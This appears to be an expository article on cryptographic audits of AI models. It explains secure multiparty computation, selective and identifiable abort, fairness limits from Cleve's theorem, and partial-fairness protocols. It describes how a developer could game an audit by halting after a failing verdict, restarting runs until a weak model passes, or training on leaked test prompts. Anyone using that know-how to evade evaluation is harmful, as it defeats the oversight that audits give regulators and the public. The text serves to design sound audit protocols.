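# Selective abort, fairness and identifiable abort when an AI developer can halt a secure audit

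## How a cryptographic audit works and what it means to halt one

A cryptographic audit tests an AI model without revealing the model to the tester or the test questions to the model's owner. Each side enters its secret into a joint computation and learns only the verdict. The technique, secure multiparty computation (MPC), dates from the 1980s, when cryptographers showed that people who distrust one another can compute a function of their private inputs and reveal nothing except the agreed output. A well-known weakness of these protocols is that a party can stop partway through, and the security guarantee most of them offer allows it to do so after it has read the result and before anyone else has.

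### A model, 1,000 prompts and a threshold

Suppose an outside auditor wants to know how often a developer's language model gives dangerous answers. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The commitment is a short string that binds the developer to those weights without revealing them. The auditor holds 1,000 secret prompts. A grading program that both sides accept marks each reply safe or unsafe, and the model passes if at most 20 replies are unsafe.

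Write *w* for the weights, *p*₁ to *p*₁₀₀₀ for the prompts, and *g*(*w*, *p*) for the grade, which is 1 if the model's reply to *p* is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The two sides want to compute

verdict = pass if *g*(*w*, *p*₁) + … + *g*(*w*, *p*₁₀₀₀) ≤ 20, otherwise fail.

The auditor and the developer should both learn that single bit. The auditor should not see *w*, the developer should not see any prompt, and neither needs the exact count.

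The developer's reasons for secrecy are mostly commercial. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who steals the weights gets the model without paying that cost. Governments and developers also worry about misuse, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

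The auditor also has reasons to keep its tests secret. If the prompts leak into a developer's training data, a good score may only show that the model has seen the test before. Knowing the test method can be enough to game it. Bucknall et al. cite the Volkswagen case, in which software detected the official emissions test from cues such as steering-wheel position and air pressure, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. Some prompts, such as those about cyberattacks, are dangerous to share.

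The usual arrangement protects only the developer. As Bucknall and colleagues describe it, evaluators send their prompts to the model through an interface the developer hosts, and have to trust that the developer keeps no copies. Wary of this, the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" question set and held back their fully private one. Evaluators also have to trust that the model behind the interface is the one customers will get.

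### The tools

Most MPC protocols are based on secret sharing. In the additive version, the developer splits each weight *x* into a random number *r*, which it sends to the auditor, and *x* − *r*, which it keeps. The arithmetic is modulo a large number, so *r* alone looks like noise. The auditor splits the prompts the same way, and both sides then compute on the shares. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes this version and its alternatives.

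Addition is easy: each side adds its own shares, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplication takes a trick. The two sides prepare in advance a random triple *a*, *b* and *c* = *ab*, of which each holds only shares. To multiply *x* and *y* they reveal *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, which give nothing away because *a* and *b* are random, and then use the identity

*xy* = *c* + *d*·*b* + *e*·*a* + *d*·*e*.

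Since *d* and *e* are now public, each side can compute its share of the right-hand side on its own. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so this method is enough in principle, though comparisons take more work in this form. The main alternative is the garbled circuit, in which one party encrypts the whole computation gate by gate and the other evaluates it without being able to read the intermediate values.

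At the end of the shared computation, each side holds one share of the verdict, and neither share reveals anything alone. One side therefore has to send its share first. If the auditor does, the developer can add the two shares, see that the verdict is "fail", and stop without sending its own.

Whether a developer would halt the audit depends on the kind of cheating we assume. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, and malicious if it may deviate in any way. Halting is a deviation, perhaps the simplest one, so a proof of security against semi-honest parties does not cover it.

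Two further tools hold a malicious party to its instructions. The commitment is one. The developer can make it by running the weights, together with a random string, through a cryptographic hash function. The output hides the weights, and the developer cannot later find different weights that fit it. In the audit, the joint computation has to include a check that the weights going in match the published commitment. Otherwise the developer could feed in a tamer model and get a perfectly correct verdict on the wrong thing. (The commitment does not show that customers will get the committed model. That takes a separate check.)

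The other is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else. In the classic construction, each party attaches to every message a proof that it computed the message from its committed input as the protocol prescribes. De Viti and her co-authors note that this adds high overhead, and they describe later checks that add less overhead. Such a proof lets the other parties detect a bad message, but it cannot make a party send the next one.

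An audit can also use zero-knowledge proofs alone, with the developer proving that the committed model got a certain score on a certain test. The problem, according to Bucknall and colleagues, is that existing proposals assume the developer can see the whole test.

Enclaves replace most of this mathematics with hardware. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted and can attest to outsiders which program it is running. The developer loads the weights, the auditor loads the prompts, and both rely on the chip's maker to have built it properly. Bucknall and his co-authors discuss one early demonstration, which handled only benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. A double-blind pilot followed in 2026. An enclave does not prevent halts either, because whoever runs the machine can switch it off.

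### The imaginary referee

Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with an imaginary ideal, because no list of attacks to block would ever be complete. *Secure Multi-Party Computation without Agreement* (Goldwasser and Lindell, 2005) describes the standard approach. In the imaginary world, the developer gives its weights and the auditor gives its prompts to an incorruptible referee, who computes the verdict and tells them both. Nobody learns anything beyond the verdict, the verdict is correct, and the developer has to choose its input without seeing the prompts. A real protocol, which has no referee, is secure if a cheater can do no more harm in it than in the imaginary world.

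The formal version asks for a simulator. For every efficient attacker on the real protocol there must be an attacker in the referee's world who produces an indistinguishable outcome. An observer picks the inputs, watches either the real run or the imaginary one, and outputs 1 or 0. Bartusek, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Multi-Party Computation With Aborts*, state the requirement as

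|Pr[observer outputs 1 in the real run] − Pr[observer outputs 1 in the imaginary run]| < negl(λ),

where λ is roughly the length of the cryptographic keys and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. So whatever a developer can get out of the real protocol, it could have got out of the referee, and the referee gives it only the verdict.

"Security with abort", the guarantee that most practical protocols offer, changes the referee's script. Following the definition that Cohen, Haitner and colleagues (2021), in *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation*, use, an audit with a cheating developer goes like this:

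1. The auditor and the developer send their inputs to the referee. The developer may send any weights it likes.
2. The developer may now tell the referee to stop. If it does, the auditor receives only an abort notice, and nobody has learned the verdict.
3. Otherwise the referee computes the verdict and tells the developer.
4. The developer may again tell the referee to stop. If it does, the auditor receives only an abort notice.
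5. Otherwise the referee tells the auditor.

The fourth step lets the developer suppress the verdict but not change it. Cohen and colleagues stress that the cheater also never gets "to learn anything more" than its output. Cryptographers accept the risk of suppression because Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can remove it for every function once half or more of the parties may cheat. They call that setting a dishonest majority, and it includes any two-party audit, because one cheating party is half of the total.

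The order of delivery can be reversed, though. Goldwasser and Lindell define "partial fairness", in which the protocol designates one party, and the outcome is fair to everyone as long as that party is honest. If the auditor is the designated party, a developer that stops early does not get the verdict. The auditor can then read the result and withhold it, so the change is an improvement only if the developer can trust the auditor.

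### What the auditor is left with

Cryptographers distinguish several grades of guarantee by what a cheater can still do and what the honest parties know afterwards. Some of these grades are equivalent when only two parties take part, so we add a regulator to the computation as a third party, who is honest like the auditor and also entitled to the verdict.

| Guarantee | What the cheating developer can still do | What the auditor holds after the developer stops |
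|---|---|---|
| Selective abort | Read the verdict, then pick who else gets it | The correct verdict or an abort notice, and no assurance that the regulator holds the same |
| Unanimous abort | Read the verdict, then deny it to everyone | An abort notice, and the knowledge that the regulator has one too |
| Identifiable abort | The same, but the honest parties learn who did it | An abort notice with the developer's name, on which the regulator agrees |
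| Publicly identifiable abort | The same, but outsiders learn it as well | An abort notice with the developer's name, which a court or a journalist can verify |
| Fairness | Stop the run before anyone has the verdict | An abort notice, and the knowledge that the developer has no verdict either |
| Guaranteed output delivery | Nothing that prevents a result | A verdict |

In the definition of selective abort that Bartusek and colleagues use, the cheater receives its own output and then gives the referee a list of honest parties, each of which gets an abort notice instead of the result. This weak guarantee is common because parties that can only message each other in pairs cannot easily be sure that everyone received the same message. They use a lightweight substitute for broadcast, proposed by Goldwasser and Lindell, in which each recipient repeats the message to all the others and anyone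 who receives two versions stops. Suppose the auditor broadcasts a message in the last round and the developer repeats a false copy to the regulator alone. The regulator receives two versions and stops, while the auditor notices nothing and finishes with a verdict. Cohen, Garay and Zikas observe in *Broadcast-Optimal Two-Round MPC* that most if not all practical implementations use this substitute and can therefore achieve only selective abort.

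People also use "selective abort" loosely, for a developer that finishes an audit when it likes the result and abandons it otherwise. "Result-dependent halt" is a clearer name for this, because the strict term concerns which parties get the output, whatever the cheater's reason for stopping. The strict sense means almost nothing in a two-party audit, where the auditor is the only honest party to leave out. The concern in such an audit is a result-dependent halt.

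With two parties, identifiable abort is useful only to third parties, because an honest auditor whose counterpart has gone silent already knows whom to blame. Third parties have trouble judging who is at fault when the auditor says that the developer went silent while the developer says that it sent its messages on time. Kondi and Ravi, in *Separating Broadcast from Cheater Identification*, call silence notoriously difficult to deal with because nobody outside a private channel can see what passed through it. The standard remedy is to route all messages through a channel that everyone can watch. Even then, Kondi and Ravi would keep proof of silence separate from proof of a malformed message, so that silence can be punished less harshly, because networks sometimes fail.

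Publicly identifiable abort also lets people who took no part identify a cheater. In *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability* (Baum, Orsini and colleagues), the parties post values to a public bulletin board, and any outsider can use them to either confirm the result or name a cheater. *MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rivinius, 2025) treats the property as critical for accountability when clients outsource a computation to servers. In an audit, the obvious outsiders are the public and a regulator that never joined the run.

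The four kinds of abort in the table are in order, each including the ones above it, but fairness is a separate property. A protocol can be fair without identifying the cheater, or identify the cheater after letting it read the verdict. Cohen, Haitner and their co-authors define a combination of the two, in which the cheater can abort only before it learns anything and is identified if it does. Guaranteed delivery doesn't imply identification either, since, as Kondi and Ravi point out, a protocol can recover from cheating without establishing who cheated.

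Guaranteed delivery is useful in an audit only if the real weights are already in the system, in a form the developer cannot withdraw, before the developer has any reason to leave. Cohen and Lindell (2016) note that a fair two-party protocol can guarantee output with little extra work. If the other side stops, the honest party substitutes a default input and computes the function alone. This is a sensible fallback for many functions, but an auditor who used it would get a verdict on the default weights, not on the developer's model. If the computation checks the weights against the commitment, as it should, the default weights would fail the check.

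### Three different harms

A halted audit can hurt the auditor in three ways, and a protection against one of them may do nothing about the others.

The most obvious harm is that the developer can see a "fail" result and halt the audit before the auditor receives it. Fairness would prevent this, but security with abort allows it, as do the stronger versions that identify the party that halted the audit.

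A halt can also leak information about the secret prompts. Suppose the audit uses a garbled circuit, which the developer encrypts and the auditor evaluates. For every bit of every prompt, the developer prepares two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. A sub-protocol called oblivious transfer gives the auditor the key for the actual bit without showing the developer which key that was. A dishonest developer can spoil the 1-key for the first bit. The run still finishes if the bit is 0, but if it is 1 the auditor gets garbage and has to stop, so the developer learns the bit by seeing whether the run stops. Cryptographers call this selective failure. It differs from selective abort because the honest party is the one that stops, and part of its input leaks. Security with abort rules this out. In the referee's world, the developer knows at most the verdict when it orders a stop, so whether the run stops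 can't tell it anything else about the prompts. The protection holds only for protocols with a proof of security against malicious parties, and only if the software matches the proof.

The remaining harm comes from restarts, because a developer that can halt after a bad result and ask for another run can keep trying until the model passes by chance. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 2.5% of relevant prompts, so that it would be expected to give 25 in 1,000 and fail. If the auditor draws fresh prompts each time, the binomial distribution gives the model about an 18% chance of falling below the threshold on any one run. If the developer passes off the failures as technical faults, the chance that at least one run passes is 63% with five attempts and 87% with ten. Each verdict is correct for its own run, so the restarts don't violate the cryptographic definition of a single run.

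Part of this problem is easy to fix. If the prompts and the random choices in the model's sampling stay the same from run to run, the same committed weights give the same verdict, so halting and retrying cannot change it. The auditor would also have to refuse new commitments, or the developer could patch the model between attempts. Fairness would help too, because a developer that can halt only before learning the verdict cannot choose which runs to halt based on their verdicts. It could still guess the verdict, for instance by testing the model on 1,000 prompts of its own, and halt if the results looked bad.

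The cryptographic literature treats repeated halts mainly as a denial-of-service attack, and its standard defence is identifiable abort. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas began the systematic study of identifiable abort with such attacks in mind. Baum, Orsini and their co-authors explain that it lets the honest parties agree on a cheater, exclude that party and run the protocol again. This works for an auction with fifty bidders, but an auditor cannot continue without the developer, because nobody else has the model. Naming the developer can then deter it only through consequences outside the protocol, such as the financial penalties and damage to reputation that Kondi and Ravi mention.

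## Proofs about fairness when half the parties may cheat

A protocol that gave the verdict to the developer and the auditor at the same moment would prevent result-dependent halts. No protocol can do this exactly over a network, because somebody has to send the last message. A designer could try to approximate it, for instance by releasing the verdict a little at a time over many rounds. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, worked out how close a protocol can come for a coin toss, the simplest joint computation, in which neither side has a secret input.

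### Quitting a coin toss

Alice and Bob can toss a coin by telephone as follows. Alice picks a random bit *a* and sends Bob a commitment to it. Bob picks a random bit *b* and sends it openly. Alice then opens her commitment, and both take the exclusive-or of the two bits, *a* ⊕ *b*, as the result. This is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If either stops responding, the other tosses a coin alone and uses that result.

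In *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, Beimel, Omri and Orlov show how a cheating Alice exploits this. If she wants a 1, she waits for Bob to send *b*, at which point she knows the result and he doesn't. She opens her commitment if the result is 1 and stops responding if it is 0, in which case Bob tosses his own coin and gets a 1 half the time. Bob therefore ends up with a 1 three times out of four, although Alice never sends a false message.

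Cryptographers measure this damage as bias, the distance between the probability of an outcome and one half. Here the bias is 1/4. More rounds can reduce it, but Cleve's theorem limits how much.

The theorem concerns two parties, A and B, who run *r* rounds. In each round A sends B a message and B replies. If both are honest, their output bits agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Cleve proved that at least one of the two can then bias the other's output by at least

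ε / (4*r* + 1)

merely by quitting early at a well-chosen moment. The agreement condition is weak, but the theorem needs it. Two people who ignore each other and toss separate coins agree half the time, so ε is 0, and neither can influence the other at all.

### The proof

The proof starts from what an honest party outputs when the other stops sending messages. If B stops at round *i*, A must still output a bit, *a*ᵢ. A can compute *a*ᵢ before sending its round-*i* message, because the bit depends only on what A has received so far. Let *a*ᵣ₊₁ be A's output after a complete run. Let *b*ᵢ be B's output if A stops after sending its round-*i* message, so *b*₀ is B's output if A never sends anything and *b*ᵣ is B's output after a complete run.

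As the run goes on, these bits become available in the order

*b*₀ and *a*₁, then *b*₁, *a*₂, *b*₂, …, *a*ᵣ, *b*ᵣ, *a*ᵣ₊₁.

At the start, *b*₀ and *a*₁ are independent because the parties have exchanged nothing. At the end, *b*ᵣ and *a*ᵣ₊₁ agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. This agreement must develop over the steps in between, and at each step that adds to it, one party knows something about the result that the other doesn't know yet.

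Cleve turns this into 4*r* + 1 ways of quitting. A has two for each round *i*. To push B towards 0, A follows the protocol up to round *i* and computes *a*ᵢ. If *a*ᵢ is 0, A sends its message for the round and then quits, which leaves B with *b*ᵢ. If *a*ᵢ is 1, A quits at once, which leaves B with the older bit *b*ᵢ₋₁. A's other strategy does the reverse and pushes B towards 1. B has two matching strategies per round, in which it looks at *b*ᵢ and leaves A with either *a*ᵢ₊₁ or *a*ᵢ. Together these make 4*r* strategies. In the remaining one, A quits before sending anything, and B outputs *b*₀.

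Now add up the biases. A's two strategies for round *i* together contribute

Pr[*a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ] − Pr[*a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ₋₁],

and B's two contribute

Pr[*a*ᵢ₊₁ = *b*ᵢ] − Pr[*a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ].

The term Pr[*a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ] cancels. Summed over all rounds, nearly everything else cancels too, and what remains is

Pr[*a*ᵣ₊₁ = *b*ᵣ] − Pr[*a*₁ = *b*₀].

The first term is at least 1/2 + ε. The second compares two independent bits, so it is at most the probability of the more likely value of *b*₀, which is 1/2 plus the bias from quitting at the very start. Adding that bias makes the total at least ε. The total is a sum of 4*r* + 1 biases, so at least one of them is at least ε / (4*r* + 1), which proves the theorem.

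If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the floor becomes 1/(8*r* + 2). For 100 rounds that is 1/802, or about 0.00125, so a cheater can raise an even chance to at least 50.125%. Most people would accept that bias, but cryptographers usually want a cheater's advantage to shrink faster than one over any polynomial, and this floor shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. Reducing the bias to one in a million takes at least 125,000 rounds, and reducing it to 2⁻⁴⁰ takes at least about 137 billion.

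The party that quits also needs no special skill. It runs the honest program, checks the bit it would output if the other party stopped, and decides whether to continue. Stronger encryption therefore doesn't help. The theorem doesn't determine which party has the advantage, so the designer of an audit could give it to the auditor.

### How close protocols have come

Cleve also gave a protocol with a bias of order 1/√*r*. B first commits to *r* random bits. In each round A sends a random bit, B opens one of its own, and the exclusive-or of the two counts as a vote. The result is the majority of the *r* votes. If B quits, A fills in the missing bits at random. By quitting, B can suppress only the one vote it has seen but not yet revealed, and a single vote matters only when the others are nearly tied. With 100 rounds the bias is on the order of 0.1, far above the lower bound of 0.00125.

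The gap stayed open for more than twenty years, until *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, closed it with a hidden round. Before the toss, the two parties run an ordinary protocol that guarantees only security with abort. This protocol secretly picks a round *i*\* between 1 and *r* and prepares a bit for each party in every round. Before round *i*\*, these bits are random and independent. From *i*\* onwards, they all equal one random bit *c*. Each party holds only shares of the bits, so neither can read them yet. In each round the parties swap that round's shares, and if one party quits, the other outputs the last bit it learned.

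If a party quits before round *i*\*, the other is left with a random bit that is independent of everything the quitter has seen. After round *i*\* both already have *c*, so quitting changes nothing. A party can therefore bias the result only by quitting exactly in round *i*\*, and it can do so with probability at most 1/*r*, because until then its bits look the same whatever *i*\* is. Even then, the other party's random bit equals *c* half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2*r*). Moran and his co-authors roughly halve this bound, to 1/(4*r* − *k*) for some constant *k*, by letting the parties take turns learning their bit first. A party can then gain from quitting only if *i*\* falls on one of its own turns. With 100 rounds the new bound is roughly 0.0025, about twice Cleve's lower bound.

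Adding parties doesn't remove the lower bound on bias as long as about half of them may collude. Cleve proves this by splitting the *s* parties into two halves and letting one player act for each half. This turns a protocol with *r* rounds and *c* communication channels into a two-player protocol with at most *r*·*s*·*c* rounds, so one half can bias an honest party's output by at least ε / (4*rsc* + 1). Beimel and colleagues extend the hidden round to groups in which fewer than two thirds cheat. With five parties, three of them cheating, the bias is 8/(*r* − *k*) for some constant *k*. For larger groups with a fixed share of honest members, Cohen and colleagues reduce the number of rounds by having a small random committee toss the coin for everybody. They also cite a newer lower bound showing that someone can always cause a bias of nearly 1/√*r* once the number of parties grows as a power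 of *r*.

### From coins to verdicts

A completely fair protocol for computing the exclusive-or *x* ⊕ *y* would also give Alice and Bob a fair coin toss. Each could enter a random bit and take the output as their coin. If Bob's bit is random and Alice has to choose hers without seeing it, the output is random whatever she enters. If she quits, fairness means that she has learned nothing, and Bob can substitute 0 for her bit and output his own. Bob's coin is unbiased either way, and the same argument protects Alice. Cleve proved that no such coin toss exists, so there is no completely fair protocol for exclusive-or and no general method that makes every computation fair.

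The same argument shows that the developer and the auditor can't guarantee fairness by running the computationally heavy part of the audit with an ordinary protocol, ending up with one share each of the verdict, and then combining the shares with a separate fair procedure. A procedure that could fairly open any shared bit could also fairly open a shared random bit, which would give them the fair coin toss already ruled out. The difficulty is in the last exchange, so making the earlier computation more efficient or more secure doesn't help.

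### Functions that can be fair

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can compute some interesting functions with complete fairness, which cryptographers had for some twenty years believed Cleve's result ruled out. It gave completely fair protocols for the logical AND and OR of two bits, and for the millionaires' problem, in which two people find out whether the first is richer than the second without revealing their wealth.

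In their millionaires' protocol, each party's wealth determines when that party learns whether the first person is richer. Suppose the first person owns *i* and the second owns *j*, both whole numbers from 1 to *m*. The protocol has *m* rounds, and the first person learns the answer in round *i* and the second in round *j*. If the first person quits in round *k* and the second has no answer yet, the second assumes that the first owns *k* and works out the answer alone. Since *j* is at least *k*, that answer is "not richer". If the first person had already learned the true answer, then *i* is at most *k* and therefore at most *j*, so the true answer is also "not richer". If the first person quit before round *i*, they had not learned the answer either, so they gained no unfair advantage.

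The protocol needs one round for every possible input, so Gordon and his co-authors restrict it to inputs with polynomially many possible values. A single model weight stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 values, which is feasible. Two weights together can take 4.3 billion, and a language model has billions of weights, so the protocol cannot take a whole model as its input.

An audit also has a property that this first protocol can't handle, which Gordon and his co-authors call an embedded XOR. For example, one model may give unsafe answers only about hacking and another only about chemistry. Given a set of prompts on each subject, each model fails one set and passes the other, which is the table of exclusive-or. Their second protocol, which uses a hidden round much as the coin toss does, is fair for some functions with an embedded XOR. They also prove that any fair protocol for a function with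 an embedded XOR needs a number of rounds that grows faster than the logarithm of the security parameter.

Several more papers worked out which functions those are. *Towards Characterizing Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Asharov, 2014) showed that fairness is possible for functions with any finite range of outputs, including some that return a count or a grade. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, by Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, then gave an exact test for functions with a one-bit output that both parties receive. The test uses a table of the function's outputs, with a row for each input of one party and a column for each input of the other. The function can be computed with complete fairness if and only if the rows can be multiplied by numbers that add up to 1 and then summed to give a row of all ones or all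 zeros, or the same can be done with the columns.

Exclusive-or fails the test. Its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two entries of any permitted combination add up to 1, which rules out (1, 1) and (0, 0). Adding a third row (1, 1) makes the function pass, because that row is itself a permitted combination.

A pass/fail audit also meets the condition. A model that refuses every request gives no unsafe replies, so it passes every set of prompts and its row is all ones. An audit that checks the weights against a commitment would reject that model, but if it counts all rejected weights as "fail", their rows are all zeros, which also meets the condition. So Cleve's theorem doesn't rule out a completely fair audit. The obstacle is the size of the audit's table, which would have a row for every possible set of weights. Asharov et al. prove their result for a fixed finite table, and the number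 of rounds depends on a constant determined by that table.

### Fairness up to a small error

The alternative is to accept a small, controlled amount of unfairness. Early proposals did this by gradual release, in which both sides need about the same amount of further computing to work out the result at any point. Gordon and Katz (2010), in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, object that this gives an advantage to the party with more computing power. In an audit, that would nearly always be the developer. Other proposals add noise to the result and reduce it each round, so that both sides grow confident together. This fails when a party already has information about the result, and a developer that has tested its own model has a lot of it.

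Gordon and Katz use a definition that covers such cases by keeping the perfectly fair referee but relaxing the comparison. A protocol is 1/*p*-secure if no efficient observer can tell a real run from one with the referee with an advantage of more than 1/*p*, plus a negligible amount. With *p* = 100, quitting can shift the probability of any outcome by at most about one percentage point.

Their protocol again hides a round *i*\* among *r* rounds. Before round *i*\*, each party receives a dummy, which is the function's output on that party's real input and a random input in place of the other party's. From round *i*\* on, both parties receive the true output. A developer that knows its model is bad could recognise the switch. If the model passes nearly every random set of prompts but fails the set the auditor chose, the first "fail" gives away round *i*\*. Gordon and Katz therefore replace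 each of the developer's dummies, with probability 1/*p*, by a random value from the possible outputs.

With two possible outputs, each verdict then appears in a dummy round with probability at least 1/(2*p*). Gordon and Katz prove that if the true output appears in each dummy round with probability at least α, a party has at most a 1/(α*r*) chance of quitting exactly in round *i*\*, even if it knows the output in advance. Setting *r* = 2*p*² makes that bound 1/*p*. In general, the protocol needs *p*² rounds for each possible output of one party. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the size of the inputs, so the protocol works for model weights as long as the verdict is short. The table compares a pass/fail verdict with an exact count of unsafe replies among 1,000 prompts, which has 1,001 possible values.

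| Permitted error 1/*p* | Rounds for pass/fail | Rounds for an exact count |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 200 | 100,100 |
| 1/100 | 20,000 | 10,010,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,001,000,000 |

For the 20,000 rounds in the pass/fail column, exchanging the messages takes about 17 minutes if each round trip takes 50 milliseconds. Preparing the rounds takes much more work. The dummies are real evaluations of the function, and the secure computation has to prepare all of them because nobody may know which rounds are dummies. A literal implementation would run up to two complete audits per round, or up to 40,000 audits for one verdict with an error of 1%.

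The dummies are also a problem for the auditor. If the developer quits before round *i*\*, the auditor outputs its latest dummy, which is the verdict on a model with random weights, not the developer's model. A model with random weights produces gibberish, which a grader would probably mark as safe, so the auditor would record a "pass". If the audit checks the weights against the commitment and fails any mismatch, the auditor records a "fail" instead.

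Security with abort never puts an honest party in this position, because the party gets either the correct output or a notice that there is none. Gordon and Katz prove that one can't always have both guarantees. For the function that tests whether two parties' long secret strings are equal, no protocol that is secure with abort can also be 1/*p*-secure for any *p* noticeably above 4. Both guarantees are possible if one party's input has only polynomially many possible values, and *p* rounds per possible value are then enough. An auditor that picks its test from a public list of 1,000 prompt sets could have both, with an error of 1%, in 100,000 rounds. But a developer could prepare for a public list, which defeats much of the purpose of secret prompts.

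If the inputs and the output are all long, even a weak version of partial fairness can be impossible. Gordon and Katz construct a function that swaps two parties' long authenticated secrets, and show that no protocol computes it with *p* noticeably above 2. An auditor that wants a detailed report as its output can't rely on partial fairness.

### When only the auditor receives the verdict

All of this assumes that both parties are meant to receive the output. If only the auditor receives it, the classical problem goes away. The referee never tells the developer the verdict, so in a protocol proven secure against malicious parties, the developer can't learn the verdict by taking part and can't base its decision to quit on it. An ordinary protocol that provides security with abort is enough, without hidden rounds.

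This also removes the benefit of restarting, which raised a weak model's chance of passing from 18% to 87% in ten attempts. A developer that sees no verdicts can't tell a passing run from a failing one, so the first run it allows to finish still has an 18% chance of passing, however many it aborts before that.

The developer may also want the verdict, in which case it must rely on the auditor to report it truthfully. The joint computation could produce the verdict already signed, so that the auditor could withhold it but not alter it. An auditor usually has less reason to withhold a verdict than a developer with a failing model does, because an auditor that withheld results would risk its reputation with everyone it works for.

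Even so, the verdict may never arrive, because the developer can decline to start the run or stop it at any point before the end. The developer can't learn the verdict from the run, but it can often predict it. Suppose the developer tests its model on 20,000 prompts much like the auditor's and finds that 3% of the replies are unsafe. The auditor's test allows 20 unsafe replies in 1,000. A model with a 3% rate passes only about 3% of the time, while one with a 1.5% rate passes about 92% of the time. The developer is in real doubt only if its model's rate is close to the 2% threshold.

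The developer can predict the audit's result only as well as its own test prompts resemble the auditor's, so keeping the auditor's prompts secret matters here too. The developer's forecast will be poor if those prompts probe weaknesses it never thought to test. But if they come from well-known families of questions that the developer trains against, it knows the result in advance and can decline to start the audit instead of aborting it partway through.

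No definition of fairness treats halting because of prior knowledge as cheating, because a party in the referee's world may also act on what it knew beforehand. Fairness ensures that the run gives a party no advantage in deciding whether to halt, but a well-informed developer may already know enough to decide without one.

Guaranteeing one-sided output also gets harder as more parties contribute secrets. Suppose one company supplies the model, another supplies a secret filter for its replies, and the filter company colludes with the auditor. The filter company could halt once the pair has learned something about the verdict with the real filter, and make the others continue with a substitute. The pair would then have information about two verdicts on the same secret model, where the referee would have given them only one. This is why even a single party's output can't be guaranteed for some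 functions. A result posted by the cryptologists' association IACR (2023) settles which functions of this kind allow full security, for three parties and yes-or-no outputs.

### Fairness and guaranteed delivery

An audit in which only the auditor is meant to receive output can be fair even if the auditor receives nothing, which shows why cryptographers distinguish fairness from guaranteed output delivery. Cohen and Lindell (2016), in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, were the first to study systematically when the two differ. Guaranteed delivery always implies fairness, since a party that can't stop the others from getting the output can't keep it to itself. They show that fairness doesn't imply guaranteed delivery by taking any protocol that has both and adding an opening step in which every party must announce "OK", with the run cancelled if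 anyone doesn't. The new protocol is still fair, because nobody has learned anything when the run is cancelled, but any party can now prevent delivery. Real audits that begin with the developer's consent have the same structure.

With two parties, fairness and guaranteed delivery are equivalent in theory, because the honest party can use a default input in place of the other's. With three or more parties they can differ, because the honest ones may not know whose input to replace. Cohen and Lindell's main example is the majority vote of three bits, which Gordon and Katz had already shown can be computed fairly with any number of cheaters. If the vote also had guaranteed delivery, the three parties could use it to build a reliable broadcast out of private messages. The sender would give its bit to the other two, all three would enter what they have into the vote, and a single liar couldn't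 change the outcome. Computer scientists have long known that such a broadcast is impossible without some prior setup once a third or more of the parties may cheat, so the vote can't have guaranteed delivery either. Cohen and Lindell find that this argument applies to 110 of the 256 functions that take one bit from each of three parties and return one bit.

The difference disappears again if the parties are given a broadcast channel, or if cheaters can do nothing worse than stop. With a broadcast channel, the parties can identify who caused a halt, exclude that party and run the fair computation again. The number of runs is at most one more than the number of cheaters. Neither fact helps an auditor whose only developer has left. Guaranteeing a verdict on that developer's model requires something outside the two-party protocol, such as additional parties who hold shares of the weights, or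 hardware that already contains the weights. Deposits don't guarantee a verdict, but they can make leaving expensive.

Cohen and Lindell find one class of functions for which a halt is harmless without any exclusion. In these functions, which they call default-output functions, there is a fixed output that every party can force by choosing a suitable input. For example, any party to an OR can force a 1. If a fair run of such a function stops, the honest parties output the default, so the cheater gains nothing it couldn't have gained by taking part with that input.

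An audit that counts wrong weights as "fail" has this property from the developer's side, because the developer can force a "fail" whenever it likes by submitting rubbish. An auditor that records "fail" after a halt in a fair run therefore gives the developer no new power. This makes the rule safe against a cheating developer, but it doesn't show that the model would have failed. If a regulator recorded a "fail" after every halt, an auditor could also give an honest developer's good model a "fail" by halting the run itself, unless the regulator could tell who had stopped.

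## Definitions and proofs for naming the party that stopped

A regulator that wants to treat a halted audit as a failed one has to know which side halted it. Protocols with identifiable abort establish this for people who take part in the run or can watch its messages. For a regulator that only hears about a private two-party audit afterwards, establishing which side halted it has been proved impossible.

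### The definition

Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas (2014), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*, define the property by changing the imaginary referee's instructions. The referee still computes the agreed function, but also accepts a command from the cheaters of the form

(abort, *P*),

where *P* is the name of a party. If *P* is a cheater, the referee sends (abort, *P*) to every honest party in place of the result. If *P* is honest, the referee ignores the command. A protocol has identifiable abort if cheaters can do no more harm in it than they could with this referee.

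If cheaters stop a run, all honest parties therefore learn the name of the same cheater. The cheaters can't shift the blame to an honest party, but they can still see the result before deciding whether to stop, as under ordinary security with abort.

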